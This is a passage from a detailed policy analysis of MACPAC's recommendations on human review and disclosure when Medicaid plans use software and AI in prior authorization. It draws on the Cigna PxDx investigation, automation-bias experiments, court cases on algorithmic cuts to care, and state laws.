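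The third premise has the most support in managed care, from both the existing rule and the plans' accounts. Jones and Rogers therefore don't expect most plans to make substantial changes, though they acknowledge a few might have to rework their systems. The plans' accounts don't rule out the possibility that some formally assign a reviewer but give that person almost no time to review.

There is less evidence for fee-for-service. The states that use automation there told MACPAC they require a clinician to review adverse decisions. But Jones and Rogers write that it is "not clear that all states require this safeguard", since federal rules don't. A state without the safeguard would have to find qualified reviewers and change its software to send them every request the software doesn't approve.

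Suppose a state's software denies 10,000 requests a year on medical grounds without human review. Reviewing them would cost roughly $450,000 a year at $45 each, the middle of PHTI's estimate of what a submission costs a plan. The total would be higher if physicians did all the work, and lower if reviewers approved some requests that would otherwise have led to appeals. The state would also pay for care that the software would have wrongly denied, which is the purpose of the rule.

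The Congressional Budget Office estimated no effect on direct federal spending, which gives the premise some further support. Direct spending is money that flows under standing law instead of annual appropriations. Because the federal government pays a share of states' Medicaid costs, the estimate suggests that the office expected little new review and few additional approvals. It doesn't measure what plans or providers would spend, and it isn't evidence that every state already has reviewers in place.

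The third premise is also in tension with the benefits MACPAC hopes for. If nearly every payer already has a qualified person decide denials, the requirement will cost little but prevent few mistakes. It could help more patients if many payers don't already do this, but it would then cost more.

The better argument for the requirement is that it would preserve a practice payers might otherwise abandon. One person MACPAC interviewed predicted that AI could eventually make faster and more accurate decisions than clinicians. A state that believed this and was short of money for reviewers could let software deny fee-for-service requests without violating section 440.230. Under Recommendation 2.2, the state would first have to persuade CMS to change the regulation, and the public could see the evidence and comment on it.

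## Whether human reviewers catch a tool's mistakes

In its case for Recommendations 2.1 and 2.2, MACPAC assumes that a qualified reviewer will notice when software has proposed a wrong denial. Jones and Rogers write that reviewers "can use their expertise to identify and correct course". They accept that the risk of a wrong denial remains if reviewers are hasty, or if the plan presents requests in a way that nudges them to agree. They give no figure for how often reviewers correct a tool.

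### Three ways to review a denial

Suppose software proposes to deny a tilting seat for a power wheelchair because the request doesn't mention pressure sores. One reviewer signs the denial without opening the file. Another checks the software's reason by searching the request for pressure sores, finds no mention of them and agrees. A third ignores the proposal and reads the whole record, including a therapist's note that the patient can't shift her own weight. The patient has no sores yet but is likely to get them without the seat, so this reviewer approves it.

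The plan could record all three as human review. Checking the software's reason would catch a misread file, such as one where the program missed a mention of sores. It wouldn't catch a program that checked for the wrong thing. To catch that, someone has to use the record to decide the case from scratch.

The managed care rule specifies who makes the decision but not how. According to MACPAC's transcript, Killingsworth said in March that review "can't just be a, okay, yes, I agree", repeated for file after file. She wanted an individualized clinical review of each person's needs. The final text calls for individualized determinations, which should rule out signing unread files, but a plan could argue that checking the software's reason is enough.

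### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-documented case of doctors signing unread denials comes from private insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) describe a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". They used internal documents and interviews with former employees for the investigation, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica conducted with The Capitol Forum and published.

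Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain tests and procedures. If a claim paired a test with a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, a program marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

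Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they happened after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying all these claims before and so must have built the system to deny them.

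One patient's claim went through all three kinds of review. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor signed the denial, one of about 60,000 that month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside physician reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records but still applied the wrong standard for medical necessity.

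The documents also show why an insurer might want quick signatures. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test. The savings came to about $135 per claim, so with an ordinary review many of these denials would probably have cost more than they saved.

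The well-known PxDx case is limited evidence about Medicaid prior authorization because it involved simple matching rules and bills for care that patients had already received. In March, Commissioner Heidi Allen said that reviewers using commercial AI tools had made decisions in under two seconds, which "clearly isn't meaningful". She may have been referring to PxDx, but nothing in the investigation suggests that it used machine learning. The case does show that a large insurer could put a doctor's name on every denial without having the doctor evaluate the claim.

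Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it hadn't examined claims individually as state law requires. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs but allowed the plaintiffs to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that he agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

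By August 24, 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the court to set October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. The trial was set for November 30, 2027. At the time of the August filing, the California court had not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

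### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer who opens every file may still accept the software's suggestions without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers have measured it in clinicians who make diagnoses, but apparently not yet in insurance reviewers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage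 points.

A larger American experiment tested whether explanations help. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A sound model raised their accuracy by about three points, while a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Their accuracy still fell by nine points with the biased model, which was not significantly better than the drop without explanations. This suggests that reviewers who only check a tool's reasons may miss its mistakes.

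Experience helps reviewers catch a tool's mistakes, but even experienced reviewers can miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 20% and 46% of the time, respectively.

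These experiments show that qualified people often follow bad advice, but their numbers don't apply directly to insurance. The experiments included far more planted errors than a good tool would make. A reviewer who has seen the software be right 50 times in a row may check the next file less carefully. Reviewers also handle many similar requests, never meet the patient, and may work for a company that tracks their speed. But they have written criteria to apply, which may make a wrong denial easier to spot than a doubtful shadow on a mammogram. Gerstorff, who worried in April that reviewers might rely on the AI, thought the risk of losing a professional credential would make them take a decision seriously.

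How a plan sets up its software also affects whether reviewers catch mistakes. If a tool can only approve requests or refer them to a reviewer, the reviewer doesn't see a recommended denial to agree with, but still knows that the software didn't approve the request.

### What a reviewer's catch rate does to 1,000 requests

Suppose a hypothetical plan receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 900 and proposes to deny 100, but 20 of those proposed denials are wrong because the patients need the care and qualify for it. The example assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct denial and that patients and providers appeal 11% of denials, as they did in Medicaid managed care in 2019. It also assumes that every appeal of a wrong denial succeeds, which is a generous assumption.

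| Share of wrong denials that reviewers catch | Wrong denials issued | Corrected on appeal | Left standing | Plan's overall denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 9.0% |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.2% |

With *w* wrong proposals, a catch rate of *d* and an appeal rate of *a*, the number left standing is

*w* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a*).

At the lowest catch rate, review and appeals together correct only four of the 20 mistakes. For a plan with that rate to match one whose reviewers catch half, people would have to appeal about half of the wrong denials instead of one in nine. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, which would put them near the middle row. The least experienced would be nearer the top.

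The plan with careless reviewers leaves about nine times as many wrong denials standing as the plan with the best ones, but their published denial rates, in the last column, differ by less than two percentage points. A slightly different mix of patients could easily hide that difference, so an outsider would find it hard to notice the careless reviewing.

### Ways to make review more than a signature

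Commissioners and others have suggested several ways to improve review. The costs of these suggestions are uncertain, so the estimates below assume that a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour and that deciding a case from scratch takes 20 minutes, which comes to $50 per case.

Killingsworth asked for an individual review of every proposed denial. This would cost $5,000 for the 100 proposed denials, compared with about 83 cents if a doctor signed them in two batches of 50 at ten seconds a batch, the speed the former Cigna doctor described.

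If the individual reviews raised the catch rate from 10% to 50%, they would prevent eight more wrong denials at roughly $600 each. That is a low cost for preventing the wrongful denial of a power wheelchair, but a high one for a blood test.

According to MACPAC's transcript, Heaphy asked in April whether a reviewer who sees that AI has already denied a request will have that denial in mind, and whether the plan could conceal it. Reviewers would then have to decide for themselves, at the same $50 a case. But if the software approves all the easy requests, reviewers will know that it didn't approve any of the requests they receive. To prevent that, the plan would have to mix in some requests that the software had approved. Adding 25 to every 100 would cost another $1,250. The plan could use copies of approved requests so that no patient waited longer.

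Hiding the software's answer from reviewers would also deprive them of useful information, such as a warning that the patient already has a working wheelchair. A plan could avoid this by having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the answer. Heaphy was open to either showing or hiding the software's suggestion. If reviewers do see it, he wanted to know whether they would also see the proprietary information behind it.

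A five-minute minimum review time would cost $12.50 a file and would have made PxDx impossible in its existing form. Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months would have taken 25,000 hours to review, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for that period. Insurers' computer logs would make a minimum easy to enforce, but reviewers could easily evade it by leaving a file open, and it would waste time on simple cases.

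A second clinician could reassess a random sample of denied requests without seeing the first decision. Checking 200 requests would cost about $10,000, whether the plan issued 2,000 denials a year or 200,000. If 18% of the denials were wrong, the estimate from the sample would usually be within about five percentage points of that figure. The second clinician can also be wrong, so the hardest files may need a panel. In *FairCare Verification* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Y. Tony Yang proposes nurse-led audits of AI tools in Medicaid and argues that CMS guidance and state contracts could establish them without new legislation.

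**Tracking how often reviewers overrule the software** costs almost nothing if the plan already stores the software's answer and the reviewer's. In the example, reviewers would overrule 2%, 10% or 18% of proposed denials. But the rate could be 2% because reviewers are careless or because the software is nearly always right. A plan could find out which by mixing in old requests with known answers, planting errors in the software's proposed decisions on them, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

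McCarthy suggested instead financially penalizing plans when the state overturns many of their denials. This would give plans a reason to find their own mistakes without telling them how. However, so few patients reach a state hearing that a plan could catch few of its mistakes and still pay very little.

MACPAC's final text requires none of these measures. Audits and planted errors would be the best first steps, because they are inexpensive and measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Plans could then reserve blind review for high-stakes decisions that require a lot of judgment, such as cuts to home care hours.

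### Whether people would do better without the software

McCarthy told his colleagues in March that eight to ten years earlier, when some of them ran Medicaid programs, "we only had humans involved, and we had all these same issues". He supported human review but said it wasn't a panacea, since a qualified reviewer might not have kept up with current practice. The inspector general's findings on Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 support him, because many of the mistakes could have happened without advanced software. A fair test would therefore compare software and reviewers working together with reviewers working alone, rather than with perfect decisions.

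Software could also become more accurate than human reviewers. Killingsworth cited a study in which AI reviewed legal contracts faster and more accurately than highly paid lawyers, and said well-developed AI might someday be the one that should make these decisions. Contract review is only loosely comparable to prior authorization. The Brazilian study of specialist referrals, in which a model did slightly better than human gatekeepers, is a closer comparison. Hartman, a physician, saw promise in using AI for requests with clear clinical guidelines, such as removing a child's tonsils, where physicians already know what Medicaid requires. Software is less likely to have an advantage when the relevant facts aren't in the record, such as what help a disabled person needs to leave an apartment.

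If software did become more accurate than reviewers, having them review its denials could increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose the software proposed 100 denials, of which five were wrong, and reviewers judged each file correctly 80% of the time. They would correct four of the five wrong denials, leaving one, but they would also wrongly approve 19 of the other 95 requests, so total mistakes would rise from five to 20.

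### What happens when only denials need a person

MACPAC's recommendations let software approve requests by itself but require a person to authorize denials. A reviewer who sees only proposed denials can turn them into approvals but can't create new denials. Even a mediocre reviewer can therefore reduce the number of patients wrongly denied care, while increasing spending on unnecessary care. Whether that is a good trade depends on the service. An unnecessary scan may cost a few hundred dollars, while someone denied needed help at home may end up in a hospital.

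Nobody has to check the 900 automatic approvals. If 3% of them were for unneeded care, the plan would pay for 27 such services, and providers might learn which wording gets a request approved. McCarthy noted that states are short of money and expect prior authorization to help control fraud and waste. A plan could audit a sample of approvals for the same $50 a file, without making patients wait.

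The asymmetry also makes a denial more expensive than an approval. If a real review costs $50, a plan gains nothing by denying a $40 service, even when it is sure the patient doesn't need it. Plans would have a reason to approve small requests or stop requiring authorization for them, which would spare patients and providers some paperwork. This effect depends on reviewers doing the work. If a signature costs less than a cent, as it did at the speed the former Cigna doctor described, the requirement does almost nothing to discourage denials of small requests.

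## What plans would disclose, and to whom

To check whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes, a state needs to know that the plan uses the tool and which denials the tool proposed. MACPAC wrote Recommendations 2.3 and 2.4 to help states get that information. They apply to managed care plans, so they would not cover software a state uses in its own fee-for-service program.

### Four kinds of transparency

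Commissioners and advocates often asked for "transparency" without meaning the same thing. Suppose a plan's software screens requests for power wheelchairs. The plan could disclose:

- that it uses the software
- how the software works, including its criteria, the data it reads and how the plan tested it
- what results it produces, such as the number of denials and how many the plan reversed on appeal
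- why the plan refused a tilting seat for one patient

A plan can provide one of these without the others. It could publish its code, and the patient still wouldn't know which fact led the plan to deny her request. Or it could tell her that her file showed no risk of pressure sores without mentioning that a program had searched the file.

The table shows what each audience would learn if CMS issued the guidance in 2.3 and states adopted 2.4. Other rules already require the denial reasons and published totals.

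| Audience | Whether a tool is used | How it works | Results | Reasons in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | In part | Denials and appeals, with more detail if the state asks | Yes, if the state samples files |
| CMS | If states report it | If states report it | Denials and appeals, from states' annual reports | Not routinely |
| Clinician | No | No | Published totals | A specific reason |
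| Patient | No | No | Published totals | Reasons, and the criteria on request |
| Public | No | No | Published totals | No |

The two recommendations would mostly add to what plans disclose to the state. Jones and Rogers expect neither to affect patients directly, though patients could benefit if a state found a problem and the plan fixed it.

The state is a sensible first audience because it can see patterns across thousands of requests. In his memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Yang notes that civil rights enforcement relies mainly on individual complaints, while an algorithm's harm often appears only as a statistical pattern that no single patient could detect. But a report to the state won't help patients who have to write their appeals before it arrives.

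### What the two recommendations ask for

Under Recommendation 2.3, CMS would explain how states can use their existing oversight of plans to track automation. Commissioner Nardone asked in April whether states would have to follow this guidance. Patrick Jones of MACPAC's staff replied that it "wouldn't mandate any reporting" (MACPAC 2026, April transcript), so a state could choose not to act on it.

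The Commission asked for more disclosure on a related subject in March 2024, when it recommended that CMS require states to collect and report data on denials and appeal outcomes. Federal officials told MACPAC that CMS could add questions about automation to the annual report that every state with managed care must submit.

MACPAC had reasons to ask for less this time. State officials told it that the interoperability rule had already strained their budgets and staff, and one warned against treating large and small states the same way. But the states with the fewest staff probably know the least about their plans' software, and they are also the least likely to take on a voluntary task.

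Under Recommendation 2.4, each state would decide whether to add a disclosure clause to its contracts with plans, which would then be bound by it. The clause should require plans to tell the state where they use automation and how they test, evaluate and oversee it. MACPAC leaves the timing to each state and asks states to build on existing reports where they can.

The recommendation doesn't specify what a plan has to disclose. If the clause is vague, a plan might satisfy it by writing "we use AI to support clinical review." In March, Commissioner Gerstorff suggested disclosing which data a tool uses, particularly whether it reads physicians' notes (MACPAC 2026, March transcript). For wheelchairs, a useful disclosure would be that the software reads diagnosis codes and mobility exams but not therapists' notes, and that it can approve basic chairs by itself. The state would then know to look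 for denials where the deciding evidence was in a therapist's note.

### The channels states already have

None of the people MACPAC interviewed reported using the existing channels for routine oversight of plans' automation. States sometimes learned about a plan's automation when the plan mentioned its software in a contract bid or showed it to officials during a site visit. Otherwise, a state might notice only if the plan's figures changed sharply. That is an unreliable signal because a plan with careful reviewers can have nearly the same denial rate as one with careless reviewers.

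**Readiness reviews.** Before a new plan starts serving patients, the state must review its operations, finances, services and computer systems, partly through a visit. Jones and Rogers suggest that the state could also ask for a demonstration of the plan's software or interview the staff who run it. Officials could bring 20 invented wheelchair requests and watch how they are handled. But a plan that passed its review years ago could install new software without another review.

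**External quality review.** States must hire an outside organization to review their plans regularly, including whether they follow the rules for authorizing care. CMS doesn't require these reviewers to collect particular data on prior authorization or to judge whether denials were clinically right. It could add model questions about automation to its optional guidance for interviewing a plan's staff. A state could also have the reviewers reassess a sample of denials that software proposed. However, federal rules require the compliance part of the review only once every three years, and a plan could replace its software more than once in that time.

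Each state sends CMS a Managed Care Program Annual Report on each of its managed care programs, with figures for every plan, and CMS posts it online. In 2024 CMS added questions on appeal outcomes and prior authorization, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Managed Care Monitoring and Oversight* (Brillman, 2026), a bulletin from the head of the agency's Medicaid center. States don't have to report on automation, but CMS could ask them which plans use software to approve requests and what share of denials software first proposed.

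**Plan contracts.** Contracts already specify what plans must report to the state. The other channels partly depend on these requirements, because a state can include a plan's figures in its annual report only if the plan supplies them. A contract can also require a plan to notify the state before changing its software, which would cover changes that readiness reviews miss.

### Whether the channels suit the task

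In March, Commissioner Allen found it interesting that MACPAC was proposing external quality review and the annual report as tools when states weren't using them for this purpose. She wondered whether they were poorly suited to it.

A shortage of staff is one explanation, since some states told MACPAC they lacked the time and resources to develop such oversight. But the annual report's record supports Allen's doubt. The GAO found in 2024 that states' reporting was inconsistent and incomplete, and MACPAC staff found the same in reports from 34 states for 2023. One state listed no liquidated damages (payments a contract sets for poor performance), apparently because it didn't consider them penalties, but its website showed $33.8 million for the same period.

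A question about "automation" could fail in the same way. If one plan counted simple flow charts and another counted only machine learning, the second would appear to use less automation. CMS would have to define the term in the question.

Staff had also told commissioners in January that the reports were of little use to beneficiaries or to anyone comparing states, according to HFMA's *Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, January 2026 Public Meeting* (2026), a summary by an association of health care finance professionals. The reports may have improved since, because CMS began sending states standard feedback on data problems in early 2025.

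Better data would still arrive late, because states have 180 days after the contract year ends to submit the report. If a plan introduced a faulty wheelchair rule in January 2026 and its contract followed the calendar year, the report covering that year wouldn't be due until the end of June 2027.

Allen suggested focusing less on the data source and more on the outcomes MACPAC wanted to see, such as denial rates, successful appeals and changes in the number of procedures that need approval. The final text of 2.3 lists the channels but no outcomes. Her approach would have been better, because a state that only knows it should use external quality review might collect the plan's policy on AI and stop there. If it knew it wanted the number of reversed wheelchair denials, it could get that through almost any channel.

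CMS has given more specific advice before. On March 12, a week after Allen spoke, Brillman told states to look for abrupt changes in denial rates, including rates after appeal, and for plans with rates far above the state average. He also suggested reviewing a sample of decisions. His advice on prior authorization doesn't mention software, but CMS could adapt it by asking states to compare the same figures before and after a plan installs a new tool.

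### Clauses already in state contracts

Some states already require disclosure of AI in prior authorization, though KFF's survey found that most don't. Jones and Rogers write that no state they interviewed had or planned a way to collect data on automation's use and impact. The two findings are compatible because MACPAC interviewed only some states, and a plan can disclose that it uses a tool without reporting how the tool affects patients.

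States could extend other contract clauses to software. Smithey and Melo (2026) reviewed contracts in selected states for the Center for Health Care Strategies, a health policy organization, in *Striking a Balance in Utilization Management*. Pennsylvania requires plans to submit their clinical guidelines for prior authorization to the state for approval and to post them online. If a state made clear that such a clause covered criteria written by AI, a plan that wanted to use them for wheelchairs, for example, would have to show them to the state first.

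New Jersey requires plans' staff to take tests on the criteria for substance use treatment, including inter-rater reliability tests, which measure whether different reviewers reach the same decision on the same case. A state could have a plan run its software through the same cases and report how often the software's decisions differed from the staff's.

Plans in Hawai'i report their progress in making prior authorization more innovative and streamlined, and they could describe new software in that report. The contract used by DMAS, Virginia's Medicaid agency, has a section on reporting reductions and denials of long-term services. A new field in that report could record whether software had proposed the reduction. Such additions would fit MACPAC's request that states modify existing reports instead of creating new ones.

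For patients, the contents of the denial notice matter more. Pennsylvania's contract requires the plan to cite the clinical factors it considered and explain why the patient's condition didn't meet the criteria, at a sixth-grade reading level. If the plan denied the request for lack of information, the notice must specify what is missing. New Jersey's notices must include instructions for getting the information the plan used. Smithey and Melo's interviewees cautioned that templates may not be enough to make notices clear, and the researchers suggest regular plain-language training for the people who write them.

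### The dispute over trade secrets

Beneficiary advocates told MACPAC that payers and their contractors often cite intellectual property when advocates ask to examine a tool. The advocates object that they can't contest a tool without seeing it. Allen asked how an appeal would work if the physician said the patient needed the care and the plan couldn't explain how it had reached its decision.

McFadden, who had compared this secrecy to that of commercial guidelines, thought her colleagues were "overshooting". She noted that plans also publish their own internal guidelines, and she feared that disclosing "all the guts" of an algorithm would stifle innovation.

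McFadden was right that the secrecy about criteria is older than AI, but it still does harm. A physician who can't read the criteria for a tilting seat has to guess what to document, whether a nurse or a program applies them. Pennsylvania's posting rule shows that a state can require more openness about criteria than McFadden's account of current practice suggests.

Her argument about innovation is stronger for code and training methods, which competitors could copy and few patients could use in an appeal. Patients mainly need to know which criterion the plan says they failed and which facts it relied on. Federal rules already entitle them to the reasons for a denial and, on request, the criteria.

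That right is much less useful if the only basis for a denial is a predictive model's score, because the patient can't tell from a score what evidence to send. The better rule would let a plan deny care only if it can state a written criterion and the facts that show the patient doesn't meet it, whatever the model predicted. MACPAC's call for individualized determinations is a step toward this rule but doesn't go quite that far.

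A state can see more than the public does without exposing a vendor's secrets. Jones told commissioners in April that the information states gather need not include proprietary technology or coverage criteria. This makes the proposal easier for plans to accept, but a state that never asks for the criteria can't tell whether software applies them correctly. The state could review the criteria in confidence. It could also give the plan 200 old requests with known answers and check the software's results against them, without seeing any code. Vendors may worry that public records laws would force the state to release their documents, but such laws commonly exempt trade secrets.

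The National Health Law Program points out that no standard requires plans to disclose who makes their decisions or what relevant experience those clinicians have. This information has little to do with intellectual property. A plan could tell a patient that a physical therapist had reviewed her wheelchair request without revealing anything about its software.

### What courts required in Idaho and Arkansas

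Patients have already gone to court over formulas that cut their Medicaid care. The two best-known disputes concerned state agencies' formulas for home care budgets and hours, not prior authorization as such.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state refused to explain the calculation and called the formula a trade secret. The class action that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, covered about 4,000 people and revealed the formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking budget cuts because the state's notices hadn't explained them. The next year the trial judge found that the formula rested on unreliable data and produced arbitrary budgets. He held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures when the government takes away a benefit.

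In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to assign hours of home care, and many disabled people lost hours. A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate because they didn't explain the reductions. A state court later blocked the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment.

These rulings support a right to a meaningful explanation and a fair chance to challenge the result. The Idaho case also shows that a court may reject a trade secrecy claim when patients need the formula to contest a cut. But the courts didn't say that every patient must receive the code, and getting the answers took years of litigation.

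The rulings fit some prior authorization decisions better than others. A plan that cuts a patient's home care from 20 hours a week to 15 when renewing her authorization is doing much the same thing as Arkansas did. Denying a first request for a wheelchair is less similar, because the patient isn't losing something she already has. A private plan could also dispute how far due process applies to its decisions, because due process limits governments. Federal rules separately require plans to send notices and allow appeals.

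The cases also show a gap in MACPAC's proposals. Idaho and Arkansas used their own formulas, and no recommendation would require a state to disclose its software to anyone.

### Two plans with the same denial rate

McCarthy called the draft of recommendation 2.3 probably one of the most important, but told his colleagues in April that he didn't know what to measure. He said that neither a rise nor a fall in denials is bad in itself. The figures for two invented plans show why a state needs more than the denial rate.

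| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Denials | 1,200 (12%) | 1,200 (12%) |
| Denials appealed | 120 | 120 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 30 | 90 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 25% | 75% |
| Share of all requests approved after appeal | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The plans have the same denial rate, but Plan B reverses three times as many of the denials that people appeal. A state should ask Plan B why. The last row shows how easily the public could miss the difference. Payers must publish the percentage of requests they approved after an appeal, and if they calculate it as a share of all requests, both plans' figures will look tiny.

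The reversal rate still doesn't prove that Plan A is better, because Plan A may be refusing to reverse wrong denials on appeal. To find out, the state could have clinicians reassess 200 randomly chosen denials from each plan. If they found 20 wrong at Plan A and 60 at Plan B, the state would estimate 120 and 360 wrong denials for the full year. If they found 60 wrong at both, Plan A would have made as many mistakes as Plan B and corrected only 30 of them. Sampling has uncovered serious problems before at Keystone First, a Medicaid plan in Pennsylvania. Federal auditors faulted 76% of the denials they sampled there, most commonly over missing documentation, according to the National Health Law Program.

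Now suppose that Plan B buys better software, its denials rise from 1,200 to 1,500, and a new sample finds that only 10% are wrong. Its wrong denials would fall from 360 to about 150. This illustrates McCarthy's point, because a state that looked only at the denial rate would investigate Plan B even though it was making fewer wrong denials.

Totals can also hide a problem with one service. CMS considered requiring payers to publish figures for each service but decided against it, citing confidentiality, the burden on data systems and inconsistent codes. A state could avoid many of these problems by asking its own plans for figures on a few categories, such as wheelchairs and home care, and keeping the smallest numbers confidential.

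Commissioners suggested measures besides denials. Killingsworth pointed to the speed of approvals and the number of requests software can approve immediately. Karl had heard that plans were changing how many services needed approval as review became cheaper, and wanted states to track that number. Heaphy asked about hospital stays, which might show whether patients were worse off after losing care. She also feared that plans would judge success by what they earned from denials. Hospital stays are the hardest of these measures to interpret, since people are hospitalized for many reasons besides denied care.

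These figures would show what the software contributed only if the plan also recorded the software's part in each decision. For each denial, a state would need to know whether a tool had proposed it, which version of the tool the plan was using, and whether the denial was upheld on appeal or in a second review. Plans that route requests through software probably already have most of this information. Under Recommendation 2.4, a state could require it in its next contract, but the state would have to identify these fields itself because MACPAC didn't list them.

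## State laws, federal powers and the response to the recommendations

A state can demand these records without waiting for CMS, because it writes its own contracts with plans. It could also put the human review requirement from Recommendation 2.1 into its next contract. But only CMS or Congress could impose such requirements on every state.

### How binding each instrument is

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who has to comply | How it can end |
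|---|---|---|---|
| CMS guidance | CMS | Nobody directly, since it explains duties that states and plans already have | CMS withdraws it |
| Federal regulation | CMS, after taking public comments | Every state with the kind of program it covers | CMS repeats the rulemaking process, or a court strikes it down |
| Medicaid contract | The state agency, subject to CMS review | The plans that sign it | The parties amend it, or it expires |
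| State statute | The legislature | The payers it names | The legislature repeals it, or federal law overrides it |

Guidance has more force in managed care than the table suggests. Each state's contract with a plan must already require that an "individual" with expertise make any decision to deny care, and CMS reviews those contracts. Jones and Rogers note that CMS can also audit, correct or disapprove state practices that break federal rules. If CMS announced that software may not deny care alone, a state that let its plans use software this way would risk a dispute with CMS. A plan could still challenge that interpretation in court, and a later administration could drop it without seeking public comment.

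Whether a rule appears in regulation, guidance or a contract also affects how a patient can challenge a cut in care. Suppose software alone cuts a woman's personal care from 20 hours a week to 15. If a regulation clearly prohibited this, she could cite it at her state fair hearing. She could cite guidance too, but the hearing official might give it less weight. If only the state's contract with her plan prohibited it, the state could penalize the plan, but she might have no right to enforce the contract because she isn't a party to it.

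A contract lets the state specify exactly what it wants, such as a record of each denial that software proposed, but it doesn't cover the state's own fee-for-service program. A statute can cover many more payers and usually lasts longer, but the Medicaid agency can't pass one, and an insurance commissioner often enforces it.

### The seven state laws MACPAC counted

By December 2025, seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization. The table follows Jones and Rogers, except for the Illinois entry on human review and the Maryland entry on disclosure.

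| State | Tools covered | Human role in denials | State can audit tools | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | AI | A licensed provider reviews each denial | Not listed | Not listed |
| California | AI and fixed rules | A licensed clinician decides | Yes | Written review policies |
| Illinois | AI and fixed rules | A clinical peer decides | Not listed | Not listed |
| Indiana | Not defined | None required | Not listed | Approval and denial figures, to the public |
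| Maryland | AI | AI can't be the sole basis | Yes | AI use in denials, to the state |
| Nebraska | AI | A physician or clinical peer decides | Yes | AI use, to the state, providers, enrollees and the public |
| Texas | AI and fixed rules | Only a person may deny | Yes | Not listed |

Six of the seven states, all but Indiana, require a person to review every denial, as Jones and Rogers write. Their table lists Illinois as requiring a clinician for appeals of automated denials, which would make the count five. But that entry resembles the bill as first introduced, Illinois General Assembly's *HB2472* (2023), which required a clinical peer only for appeals and let an automated process make some initial denials. Under the final version, summarized in LegiScan's *IL HB2472*, only a clinical peer may make an adverse determination based on medical necessity, even if the plan uses an algorithm in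 its review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the Illinois law the same way.

The six laws vary in strictness. Arizona requires a provider to review each denial individually, which would rule out signing denials in batches of 50, as Cigna's doctors did. A rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial is easier to evade, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature was a second basis. Maryland reduces that risk by also barring AI from replacing a provider's judgment.

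Some state laws classified as covering only AI may also cover fixed rules. Jones and Rogers place Maryland in the AI-only group, but a summary by the American Medical Association (AMA) quotes the state's reporting requirement as covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which would include a simple flow chart. Arizona's classification is also doubtful. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes Arizona's law as addressing the sole use of "any other source" besides a provider's independent review. If a coding error in a fixed rule caused many denials, patients in both states might have more protection than MACPAC's classification suggests.

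### Which of these laws reach Medicaid

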